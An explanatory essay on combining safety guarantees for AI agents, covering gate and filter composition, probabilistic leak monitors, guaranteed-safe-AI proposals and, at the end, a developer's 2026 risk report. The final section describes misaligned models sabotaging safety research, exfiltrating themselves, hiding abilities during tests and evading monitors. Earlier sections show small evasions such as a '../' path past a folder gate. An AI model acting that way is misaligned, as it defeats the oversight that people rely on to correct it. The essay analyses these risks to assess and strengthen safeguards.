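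An airline can also choose how its gate treats a case that nobody foresaw. NOMOS has two types of rule: a prohibition, which blocks a call while some condition is true, and a precondition, which blocks a call until some condition is true. If the relevant fact is missing, a prohibition lets the call through and a precondition stops it. In NOMOS, the airline's cancellation rule is a prohibition that blocks the call if the booking doesn't qualify. Written as a precondition, the rule would block every cancellation until the records showed that the booking qualified, and the agent could pass unclear cases to a person.

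## When separate guarantees are combined

An agent usually works under several guarantees at once. One might cover the gate that checks its tool calls, another the tool that reads files, and another a filter that looks for secrets in outgoing messages. The owner needs to know what these guarantees establish together, which can be much less than the separate results suggest, even when each is correct.

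### One part's guarantee as another's assumption

Engineers often prove a property of a large system one part at a time, because checking every combination of the parts' behaviour would take too long. For each part, they prove that it does its job as long as its surroundings meet some assumption. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) describes the simplest rule for joining two such proofs:

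1. Part M₁ has property P whenever its surroundings satisfy assumption A.
2. Part M₂ satisfies A, whatever M₁ does.
3. Therefore M₁ and M₂ together have property P.

For the agent that may only read the "reports" folder, M₁ could be a file reader that opens no file outside the folder, provided that every path it receives leads to a file inside. M₂ could be a gate that passes paths to the reader. If the gate passes on only paths that lead into the folder, it meets the reader's condition, and the two proofs together show that the agent can't read the payroll through this reader.

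The gate's guarantee has to imply the reader's assumption. Suppose the reader assumes that every file it is given is inside the `reports` folder, and the gate guarantees that every path begins with the text `reports/`. The path `reports/../finance/payroll.csv` begins that way, but the two dots mean "go up a folder", so the gate passes the path on and the reader opens the payroll. Both proofs are correct, but a guarantee about a path's text doesn't imply an assumption about the file's location. The owner could fix this by having the gate work out the file's real location before checking it.

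A chain of proofs also depends on every proof's assumptions. If five proofs each rely on a different assumption that has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one assumption is false could be as high as 5%.

### Guarantees that support each other

The rule works because M₂ satisfies A on its own. If M₂'s proof also relies on M₁, the reasoning can become circular, in which case neither proof establishes its conclusion.

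Suppose a company has a purchasing agent and a payments agent, and each keeps a list of approved suppliers by copying the other's. We can prove two statements:

- The purchasing list contains only genuine suppliers, provided that the payments list does.
- The payments list contains only genuine suppliers, provided that the purchasing list does.

The two statements together don't establish that both lists are good, even though each statement's conclusion is the other's proviso. If a fraudster were on both lists, neither proviso would hold, so both statements would still be true. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) describe mutual dependence of this kind as a known source of unsoundness.

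Circular dependence between guarantees is hard to avoid in practice, because the parts of a system depend on each other. Abadi and Lamport explain in *Composing Specifications* that a component only has to behave correctly when its environment does, and each component is part of the others' environment. In a later paper, *Conjoining Specifications*, they show a weakness in the obvious form of such a guarantee, "if the environment satisfies E, the system satisfies M". A system could violate M first and still comply, as long as its environment violates E later. They require instead that M stay true for at least one step longer than E.

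This makes some circular arguments valid. Suppose a person checks that both supplier lists are good at the start, and every night each agent copies the list that the other had the day before. If both lists are good on day 10, both must be good on day 11, because each is a copy of a good list. By induction, the lists stay good for ever, so no fraudster can get onto either.

The same induction doesn't work for a promise that something will eventually happen. If each agent promises to approve an invoice some time after the other does, both can wait forever without breaking their promises.

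### A three-layer design for agents

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chain of guarantees for AI agents. In its example, a caregiver tells a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone who is resting.

1. The user layer checks the robot's plan against the request and the home's rules before the robot observes anything. It guarantees that the plan includes only permitted rooms and breaks no rule.
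2. The operational layer assumes this and checks the current situation. It blocks the visit to Room 15 because of a medical procedure there, and sets a speed limit for a dimly lit corridor.
3. The functional layer assumes that the robot is in a situation that the operational layer has approved. It controls the robot's movements and guarantees that there are no collisions and that the robot never pushes too hard.

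They argue that a single check can't replace the three layers, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Nobody can tell from the plan whether Room 15 will be in use, or whether someone will step into the robot's way. The argument is convincing for a robot, but it restricts designers less than the title suggests, because a single program that ran the three checks in turn would count as a three-layer design.

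As described, the guarantees only run downwards, so they aren't circular. But information also travels up. When the robot finds furniture in Room 18, the functional layer sends a new map of obstacles to the operational layer, which can change the robot's limits. This could create a circle that Bensalem and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose the map is accurate only if the robot keeps to a safe speed, and the operational layer uses the map to decide which speeds are safe. The engineers could break the circle as the company did with its supplier lists, by basing each new limit on an earlier map made at a speed already shown to be safe.

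Each layer's guarantee holds only with some probability. For illustration, Bensalem and colleagues use 0.95 for the user layer, 0.90 for the operational layer and 0.92 for the functional layer. The chance that all three hold depends on what else the engineers know:

| What the engineers know | Calculation | Chance that all three hold |
|---|---|---|
| Only the three rates | 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 | at least 0.770 |
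| Failures are independent | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 | 0.787 |
| How often each layer holds when the earlier ones have held | 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 | 0.857 |

The first row allows for the worst case, in which no two layers fail together and the failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8% add up to 23%. The last row doesn't assume independence, but it requires measuring the 0.94 and the 0.96. This is difficult because each step an agent takes affects the next, so its steps aren't independent trials.

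One of their other formulas, presented as a lower bound on safety, is wrong. It starts from 0.770 and adds back the chance that each pair of layers fails together. But when all three layers fail at once, it adds the case back three times instead of twice. With their figures the formula gives 0.830, while their exact calculation from the same figures gives 0.826, so an engineer who relied on the formula could overstate how safe the robot is.

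Improving the other layers can't make up for a weak one. If the operational layer's rate fell to 0.75, the guaranteed minimum would fall from 0.770 to 0.62. Increasing the other two layers' rates to 0.99 would raise it to only 0.73.

### Two checks that pass when the combination fails

Sometimes the guarantees concern a single decision, each covering a different kind of error. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) studies agents that act on records returned by tools. These records may contain small errors, such as an out-of-date cached value.

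In the main example, an agent wants to approve a transaction. The record shows a risk score of 0.46 and lists a credit check as the source. The company approves transactions with credit-check scores of up to 0.60. The limit for scores from a sanctions screen (a check against lists of people and firms under sanctions) is 0.52. The source label may be wrong, and the true score may be up to 0.10 higher than the recorded one.

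| What is wrong with the record | Highest true score | Limit | Safe to approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.46 | 0.60 | Yes |
| The score | 0.56 | 0.60 | Yes |
| The source label | 0.46 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.52 | No |

An engineer who checks each error separately will conclude that the transaction is safe, but neither check covers a record that contains both errors.

Delattre and colleagues prove that separate checks of this kind do not combine in general. One check establishes that the action is safe for the recorded label and every score within ε of the recorded score. The other establishes that it is safe for the recorded score and every label that might be the true one. Both findings can be true even if the action is unsafe for some other possible label combined with some other possible score.

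The proof uses an example like the one above. Let q be the limit for the recorded label, and q − Δ the limit if the label is wrong. Then:

- the score check passes if x ≤ q − ε
- the label check passes if x ≤ q − Δ
- the combination can be unsafe if x > q − Δ − ε.

All three are true when x is above q − Δ − ε and no higher than the smaller of q − ε and q − Δ. The length of this interval is the smaller of Δ and ε. In the example, the length is 0.08, and any recorded score above 0.42 and up to 0.50 would pass both checks but could still be unsafe.

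The number of combinations doubles with each possible error, so ten things that can each be right or wrong give 1,024. Checking the record as it stands, and then with each error alone, covers 11 of them.

CAGE checks the combinations directly. For each label that might be correct, the exact version adds the largest possible error to the score and compares the result with that label's limit. It permits the action only if every label passes. This is quick because a record typically has only 8 to 18 possible labels. When a company has no written rule, CAGE can use a learned one instead, but its guarantee then applies to the learned rule, which may differ from what the company wants.

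### How often this happens, and what the joint check costs

In the researchers' tests, about 3% to 12% of ordinary records passed both separate checks but failed the joint one. For real payment transactions, the paper reports 6.4% in one sample of 10,000 and 3.3% in a larger analysis. The share depends heavily on the gap between the limits, which the researchers chose in most of the tests.

One test used limits that the researchers hadn't chosen: the income ceilings for French social housing in OpenFisca, a program that calculates taxes and benefits from the law. The ceilings vary by zone, with gaps of between €5,029 and €34,543. The researchers generated applications close to the ceilings. Of these, 1,773 passed the separate checks but could be unsafe in combination. A gate that used only the recorded values approved all of them, and CAGE approved none.

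These results show that such cases can arise under real rules, but not how common they are among deployed agents. Delattre and colleagues searched for documented examples in agents' software and found none.

Using an AI model as the judge didn't solve the problem. A model with 32 billion parameters approved 92% of records that looked safe but could be unsafe within the permitted errors. Telling a model about the possible errors made its decisions very erratic.

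The exact joint check cleared 56.8% of decisions about payments and 46.1% of decisions about data from cloud servers. People would have to review the rest. Checking combinations accounts for only part of that review, since some of the actions were unsafe on the recorded values alone. For the server data, the researchers had set the main limit so that about 30% of readings exceeded it. The versions with learned rules cleared only 2% to 14% of decisions, so people would have to review at least 86%.

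The guarantee also depends on the error limits being right. Among repeated transactions on the same card, the score could change by more than 0.10 after about ten seconds. The system wrongly allowed 1.8% of actions when it used scores up to a minute old, and 7.1% when it used scores up to 120 days old. CAGE's proof remained correct, but the true scores were outside the range the proof covered.

CAGE normally allows for only one wrong label per record, on the assumption that labelling faults occur independently and so rarely coincide. With two wrong labels per record, 12.6% of unsafe actions got through in finance tests and 29.7% in server-monitoring tests. A company could set CAGE to allow for two, but it would then have to send more decisions to people. To choose between these settings, it needs to know how often the faults occur together.

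### Two messages that are each probably harmless

The same question arises when a check gives a probability. Suppose an agent is about to send an outside service a summary of two messages. A classifier estimates a 0.45 chance that the first message is sensitive and a 0.25 chance that the second is. The company blocks any message with a risk above 0.50, so both get through.

The summary is a leak if at least one of the messages is sensitive. The chance of this is 0.45 + 0.25 − r, where r is the chance that both are. The classifier's two figures don't determine r:

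| How the risks are related | Chance that both are sensitive | Chance that at least one is |
|---|---|---|
| The second is sensitive only if the first is | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Independent | 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.1125 | 0.5875 |
| They are never both sensitive | 0 | 0.70 |

If the company applied its limit of 0.50 to the whole summary, it would allow the summary in the first case and block it in the other two. When it doesn't know how the risks are related, it can only be sure of staying within the limit by assuming the combined risk is 0.70.

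This example comes from *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) by Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, most of whom work at Google. They built a monitor that calculates the worst case over a whole sequence of an agent's actions.

Suppose an agent removes confidential details from file a, combines the result with file b and emails it to a supplier. File a is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file b with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The outgoing file is sensitive if b is, or if a is and the redaction fails. The monitor finds the worst case as follows:

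1. It lists every combination of facts, such as "a is sensitive, b is not, and the redaction fails".
2. It gives each combination an unknown probability, and requires these to add up to 1.
3. It requires them to agree with the known figures, so the combinations in which a is sensitive must add up to 0.9.
4. It looks for the probabilities that make a leak as likely as possible.

The chance of a leak here is at most 0.30. The chance that a is sensitive and the redaction fails can't exceed 0.1, since the tool fails no more often than that. In the worst case, b is sensitive only on other occasions, which adds 0.2. If all three facts were independent, the chance of a leak would be 0.272. A company that blocked risks of 0.30 or more would stop the email if it used the worst case and send it if it assumed independence.

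The exact calculation is too slow for long tasks because each extra fact doubles the number of combinations, and 20 facts already give more than a million. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, and require these figures to meet conditions that all real probabilities meet. Some sets of figures meet the conditions even though no real situation could produce them, so the approximation may overstate the risk. It can't understate the true worst case, because the figures for that case also meet the conditions.

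### What the worst-case monitor achieved

The researchers tested the monitor on recorded sequences of agents' actions, with randomly generated risk figures. They used tasks short enough for the exact calculation, and counted an action as unsafe if its exact worst-case risk was above the limit. The table gives the share of unsafe actions that each method blocked in one set of tasks, which consisted of shell commands:

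| Method | Limit 0.2 | Limit 0.5 | Limit 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast worst-case approximation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Simulation that assumes independence | 60.0% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| A separate limit for each fact | 71.6% | 70.2% | 93.9% |

On these tasks, the approximation blocked nothing that the exact calculation would have allowed. It took 0.22 seconds on average, while an earlier worst-case tool, Praline, took about a second. On a different set of problems, about leaks from cryptographic software, it was slower, taking 1.9 seconds to Praline's 0.3.

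The comparison favours the worst-case method because the worst case was also the standard for judging the results. An action that counted as unsafe might have leaked nothing, and if the risks were independent, the simulation's estimates would have been closer to the truth. The table is good evidence that the fast method approximates the slow one well, but it doesn't show how many real leaks either would prevent.

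Assuming independence can also make the risk look too high. In another test, the researchers specified that the sensitive files tended to occur together and that redaction failures were independent. With a limit of 0.2, about 39% of the simulation's blocks were unnecessary, compared with about 2% for the approximation, which could use this information.

Without information about how the failures are related, the worst-case bound becomes too high to be useful on long tasks. If an agent takes 100 actions that each have a 1% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 1% if the same rare condition causes them all, about 63% if they are independent, and 100% if no two ever occur together. A monitor that has to allow for the worst case would eventually block every action.

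Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that attackers can't change how often the tools fail. They say this is reasonable if the tools receive only trusted input or are robust to manipulation, but they leave it to others to check. The worst-case calculation can't replace this assumption, because it allows for any relationship between the failures but takes the failure rates as given. If an attacker learns that the redaction tool overlooks names with a space between each letter, and writes every name in file a that way, the tool fails every time. The outgoing file is then sensitive at least 90% of the time, although the monitor still reports a risk of no more than 30%.

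### Two safeguards that each miss 1%

Developers often add a second safeguard to catch what the first one misses. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of harmful messages, and a message does harm only if it gets past both. Multiplying the rates gives 0.01%, but this is correct only if the misses are independent. Otherwise, the share that gets past both could be anything from zero, if each filter catches everything the other misses, to 1%, if they miss the same messages.

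A third filter that also misses 1% of harmful messages doesn't improve the guarantee, because all three filters might miss the same messages, in which case 1% would still get through. If the filters' misses were independent, only one harmful message in a million would get through.

Whether it is good or bad for failures to coincide depends on how the parts work together. Here are the chances of harm for two parts that each fail 1% of the time:

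| When harm occurs | Failures never coincide | Failures are independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| If either part fails | 2% | 1.99% | 1% |
| Only if both parts fail | 0% | 0.01% | 1% |

The care robot belongs in the first row because it needs all its layers to work. Bensalem and colleagues can therefore say that a shared cause of failure makes their bounds too cautious. But when filters back each other up, a shared cause makes an estimate that assumes independent failures far too optimistic.

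Even a small shared weakness can make the combined miss rate much higher than the product of the separate rates. Suppose 0.5% of harmful messages are in a language that neither filter can process, and the filters' other misses are independent. Each filter still misses 1% of harmful messages overall, but about 0.5% get past both, which is 50 times the 0.01% we get by multiplying the two miss rates.

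Bensalem and colleagues give several reasons to expect shared weaknesses in AI agents. If several layers use the same language model, one misleading prompt could make them all fail together. Using different models helps, but these have often learned from much of the same text, and they all examine the same plan. Bensalem and colleagues suggest basing the robot's collision control on a model of its motion that has nothing in common with the language model. Repeating a check can be even less useful. Solko-Breslin and colleagues point out that if a redaction tool misses a name in a file, it will miss the name again on a second run, so two runs fail as often as one.

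An owner can measure the overlap by testing the second filter on harmful messages that got past the first. If the first misses 1% of harmful messages and the second misses 30% of those, the joint rate is 0.3%. By the rule of three, the owner would have to send about 30,000 independent harmful messages through both filters, with none getting past both, to support a joint rate as low as 0.01%.

Even then, the result wouldn't cover an attacker who exploits a separate weakness in each filter at the same time, as Ramana Kumar's proof did with two Lean checkers.

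## Proposals to prove AI systems safe against a model of the world

Gates and filters control which actions an agent can take, but they don't predict what an action will do to a patient, a road or a power grid. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking an AI system's actions against a mathematical model of their effects. The paper sets out a research agenda, and critics doubt that anyone can build good enough models. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed around the same idea.

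### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as having three parts besides the AI. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a proof that the system never breaks the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does. The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it.

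The definition covers a wide range of designs. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |
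| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: handwritten rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | A sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They write that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier can run for a limited time and report how much of the system's possible behaviour it hasn't covered.

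A strong part can't make up for a weak one. If the world model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect (level 1), even a level-10 proof establishes only what would happen in the simulator. But some useful specifications need hardly any world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in permitted places.

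### Sound models and what they cost

A world model used in a safety proof has to include everything relevant that might happen, but it doesn't have to predict which of those things will. For example, a model of a machine might imply only that its temperature stays below 50 degrees. That limit can be true, and enough to prove that the machine won't catch fire, even though it doesn't give the exact temperature.

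Consider a delivery robot that detects a person 3 metres ahead and has to stop before they meet. Its brakes take half a second to engage. If it travels at v metres per second and then slows by a metres per second every second, its stopping distance in metres is

d = 0.5v + v²/(2a).

On dry pavement, the braking deceleration a is 4, so at 2 metres per second the robot stops in 1.5 metres. On wet pavement, a is 2 and it needs 2 metres. A model that fixes a at 4 gives an exact stopping distance, but that distance is too short in the rain. A model that assumes only that a is at least 2 gives only an upper bound of 2 metres, which holds on both surfaces. The verifier only has to check the lowest permitted value of a, because weaker braking always means a longer stop.

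If the person might walk towards the robot at up to w metres per second, the model has to add w(0.5 + v/a), the distance they could cover before it stops. The robot's top speed then depends on how much the model includes:

| What the model allows for | Highest provably safe speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|
| Dry pavement, person standing still | 3.3 |
| Dry or wet pavement, person standing still | 2.6 |
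| Dry, wet or icy pavement (a at least 0.5), person standing still | 1.5 |
| Dry or wet pavement, person approaching at up to 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Dry or wet pavement, person approaching at up to 6 | 0 |

In the last row, a runner could cover the 3 metres before the brakes engage, so the proof succeeds only for a parked robot. The owner could regain some speed with a longer-range sensor, or with an ice detector that lets the robot go faster when the pavement is free of ice. But with an ice detector, the guarantee would also assume that the detector works.

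The owner could also use probabilities where good evidence supports them, such as for how often pavements freeze. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing what people might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe in every case. They doubt that anyone could build a model of such behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable.

They also give a formula for a model that might be wrong. If the model fails with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system proved safe according to the model will be safe in reality with probability at least

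(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.001, this is 99% for 10 steps, 90% for 100 and 37% for 1,000. The formula is useful only if someone can justify a value for ε, and the proof of safety doesn't supply one.

### The older dispute over program proofs

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which its designers hadn't foreseen. Officials assessing the threat decided an attack was unlikely, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York.

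Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, used this incident to explain what a program proof leaves out. Designers write both the program and its specification in terms of a model of the world. A proof shows that the program and the specification agree, but not that the model resembles the world. Even if the designers had proved the warning system correct, the proof would probably not have revealed the problem with the moon. Smith wanted computer scientists to call such results "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

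Smith also gave an example of a bad specification, which asks a program for two numbers whose product is C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification but isn't what its author wanted. If the author forbids 1, the program can return −1 and −14. Simulation doesn't solve the larger problem, because engineers build simulations from the same kind of model. Smith thought a proof could supplement experience with a system in real use but not replace it.

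Using a sound model would partly address this argument. The radar's designers could have allowed for echoes from unknown objects without thinking of the moon. But if the model allowed for any echo to have come from a harmless object, the system could never have proved that an attack was real. That would be a good reason not to let the system launch missiles automatically, but it would also make the system much less useful for warning of attacks.

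The philosopher James Fetzer made the stronger claim, in *Program verification* (1988), that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which have physical effects when they run. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". Ten verification researchers replied in an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), that Fetzer had misrepresented their field, whose purpose was never to provide an absolute guarantee.

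Much of this dispute was about what verification is meant to guarantee. Fetzer was right that no proof can prevent a chip from failing. A guarantee about a running program therefore has to assume working hardware, as seL4's published list of assumptions does, but that doesn't make the guarantee worthless.

In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) gave a shorter refutation of the claim that program verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if everything satisfies the specification, the proof takes a single step. But such a specification is vacuous, so the proof gives no information about the performance that concerned Fetzer.

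In a 2020 column quoted on egdaylight's blog, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson returned to Smith's point, writing that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, proving that programs meet their requirements would prevent few accidents, though it could still prevent many attacks, since attackers often exploit coding errors such as buffer overflows.

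### The criticisms of guaranteed safe AI, and the replies

Andrew Dickson applied similar arguments to AI in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification. Dickson expected proofs to cover, at best, rough approximations of the world for short periods. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, answers Dickson and other critics. Ammann co-wrote the 2024 paper and now directs Safeguarded AI.

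**Exact models.** Dickson argued that a proof about the world would need detailed data about its starting conditions. Ammann replied that a model has to be sound but not complete, meaning that everything it implies must be true but it can leave many questions open. This answers Dickson's objection, since the robot's owner never has to measure the pavement exactly, but it doesn't explain how the owner can know that a is never below 2.

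A model of the world can be useful even if nobody has shown that it is sound. In one of Ammann's examples, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber on the bat with three extra springs. The robot could beat most people, but Ammann acknowledges that nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error.

Dickson pointed out that the software guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered the program but not the landing. Ammann cites passenger aviation and railways among the current or near-future uses of the approach. These examples are good evidence that engineers can use formal models of physical systems, but railway engineers also control the track and signals, so they can build much of the environment to fit the model. Ammann accepts that today's verified systems are simpler than the ones the agenda is meant for, and that they take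 a lot of work to build.

Ammann argues that guarantees can still be useful if they cover only short periods. A system could run for a limited time and then shut down or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Dividing the work into short runs doesn't by itself reduce the total risk. If the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing at each step, a hundred runs of ten steps are no safer than one run of a thousand steps. The pauses help only if someone uses them to find and correct errors in the model.

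Ammann also makes a stronger suggestion, in which an advanced controller runs the system but a simpler backup takes over if the system is about to reach a state from which the backup couldn't make it safe. The delivery robot's AI could choose any route and speed as long as, after its next step, the brakes could still stop it in time. The verifier then only has to look a step or two ahead, and the protection lasts as long as the robot runs. This answers the objection for systems that have a safe state to return to. It helps less with an agent that sends emails or payments, because the backup can't take them back.

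Ammann would also have a monitor compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to the backup if they differ. This catches errors that show up before they do harm, but the warning comes too late if the robot first slides on the ice while braking for a person.

According to Dickson, most advocates promise failure rates of zero. Ammann replied that a proof can also establish a limit, such as at most a 1% chance that part of a machine overheats. The 2024 paper's definition already allowed such limits, so Ammann is right that the method does not have to promise perfection. However, the 1% limit applies to the model of the machine, and the real machine's chance of overheating may differ.

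Dickson argued that nobody could prove a DNA synthesis machine safe, because predicting what a new virus does would take a simulation of the whole human body. Ammann proposed a narrower test. A model would check every pair of a viral protein and a human cell-surface protein to see whether the two could help the virus enter a cell. If no pair could, the virus can't infect people. Because the test over-approximates the danger, it would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

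The narrower test avoids simulating a body but requires predicting a vast number of protein interactions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proposals for proofs about biology ask for something like a thousand years of progress. Ammann accepts that the full plan is too hard for current technology. The narrower test also covers only one kind of harm, since DNA can encode a toxin without making a virus.

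**Open-ended tasks.** Critics also doubted that anyone could specify safety in an open environment. Ammann proposed specifying only which states a particular system must avoid. This works for a power grid with known voltage limits, and it suits other subjects that scientists understand well, such as supply chains. Ammann agrees that it isn't promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. In 1985, Smith similarly distinguished warehouse inventories and flight paths, which are fairly regular, from negotiations, which aren't. The critics are therefore largely right about general-purpose assistants, the kind of AI most people now use.

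Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would help soon enough with models and specifications, which are harder. The prediction about proofs was correct. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications. Ordinary AI models wrote verified code for 82%, 44% or 27% of them, depending on the proof language. AI agents have also proved lean-zip's round-trip theorem. But in these cases the specification was given or easy to state. Ammann's letter acknowledges that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard", so Dickson's objection about models and specifications still stands.

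**Matching a proof to a machine.** Dickson asked how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof covers. Ammann suggested cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These could show that nobody has swapped the software, but the buyer would still have to trust the hardware's maker. ARIA's programme lists this among its unsolved problems.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

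ARIA's programme began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

The plan had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, an £18 million effort to train AI to use those tools, and applications. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced in *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* that nine teams would work on applications in safety-critical fields.

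ARIA cancelled the training effort that November. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI companies' models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. It later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

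The programme's political aim also changed. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that attackers can't easily break.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has so far produced mostly groundwork. Its list of funded projects includes 22 on theory, whose teams are defining languages for world models, specifications and proofs. They want these languages to express sound over-approximations of many kinds of system. Other teams are building software to store the models and check the proofs, and ways for people to review them.

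ARIA describes its application to medicine supply chains in most detail. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test AI systems. ARIA hasn't announced an AI system that runs a real supply chain, grid or vehicle under a guarantee proved against a world model, and it still describes its main demonstrations as future work.

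The best evidence from a real system comes from HACMS, an American military research programme that ran from 2012 to 2017. Its teams built formally verified flight-control software for vehicles including a manned helicopter, and expert attackers couldn't break it. This shows that proofs can protect software in a working aircraft, but it doesn't test the 2024 paper's claim, because the guarantee covered software security, not the effects of an AI's decisions on the world.

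Such proofs are rare because they take so much work. The seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. ARIA hopes AI can greatly reduce this effort, and by December 2026 it had chosen eight cybersecurity projects and given them £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

The move to cybersecurity makes success more likely, because engineers can describe software much more exactly than a pavement or a human cell. It also means the programme will do less to settle whether anyone can build sound models of the physical world. The cybersecurity call does include one check on the assumptions behind the proofs, which is that an independent group attacks the teams' work in every eight-week cycle. The attackers can use any weakness in the running software, including one that the model left out.

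## A developer's claim that its models pose low risk

Nobody has a proof that a whole AI model is safe, so a developer who wants to use a model has to rely on tests, monitoring and judgement. In its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, Anthropic relied on these to conclude that the risk of a catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. The report divides the argument into eight claims, which outsiders have since examined one by one.

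### What the conclusion covers

The conclusion is about the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026, mainly the two most capable, Claude Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic calls Model 2. Model 2 was slightly more capable overall, and only Anthropic's staff used it.

Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood the computation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles that Anthropic wrote for the model. This definition includes secret scheming even when the output looks harmless, but excludes honest mistakes no matter how much damage they cause.

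Anthropic considered eight pathways to catastrophe. A model could:

- hold back effort on safety research, or sabotage it
- help future misaligned models by hiding weaknesses in code or by altering their training data
- copy itself to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed inside the company
- undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments

### The eight claims

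Anthropic distinguishes misalignment that it has reason to think exists from misalignment that it doesn't know about. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it appears across a wide range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it. It is "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind,

risk = (chance that it occurs) × (expected harm if it occurs) × (share of the harm that nobody prevents).

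The formula is true by definition, so the argument depends on the claims that give its terms low values:

| Claim | Main reason | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models probably lack strong covert abilities | In tests, they were bad at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions | They weren't hiding these abilities during the tests |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The misbehaviour seen so far served the model's task | Anthropic has seen the worst kinds |
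| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, the training process and the tests gave no sign of it | New models resemble old ones, and recognising a test changes their behaviour only a little |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Similar evidence, and a model would have to get many things right | Models can't yet do that |
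| 5. Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 | A model would need many attempts, and monitors would catch one | Attempts pass through monitored systems and look suspicious |
| 6. Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent one from the kind in claim 3 | Partly claim 1, because the model would leave signs | Monitors catch what training and testing missed |
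| 7. The eight pathways are enough | Anthropic looked for others | It overlooked nothing important |
| 8. The risk from deliberately planted misalignment is low | Planting it unnoticed is difficult, and few people have a motive | No capable attacker wants to |

Claim 1 matters most, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims fail if it is false. The claims therefore don't each provide independent support for the conclusion that risk is low.

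Claim 1 has this role because most of the evidence is that Anthropic looked for severe misalignment and didn't find any. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being severely misaligned, and the tests never give a false alarm. If the tests would expose a misaligned model 90% of the time, a clean result reduces that chance to about 1.1%. If the model is good at hiding and the tests would expose it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8.2%. The evidence for claim 1 also comes from tests, and a model with strong covert abilities might conceal those abilities during testing.

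Claim 5 depends on repeated attempts. If monitors have a 10% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, they will catch at least one of 30 attempts about 96% of the time. But if a model needs only one attempt, the chance of catching it is 10%, and monitors may never catch a model that can tell when nobody is monitoring it. Anthropic treats irreversible harms separately, since catching a model afterwards doesn't undo them.

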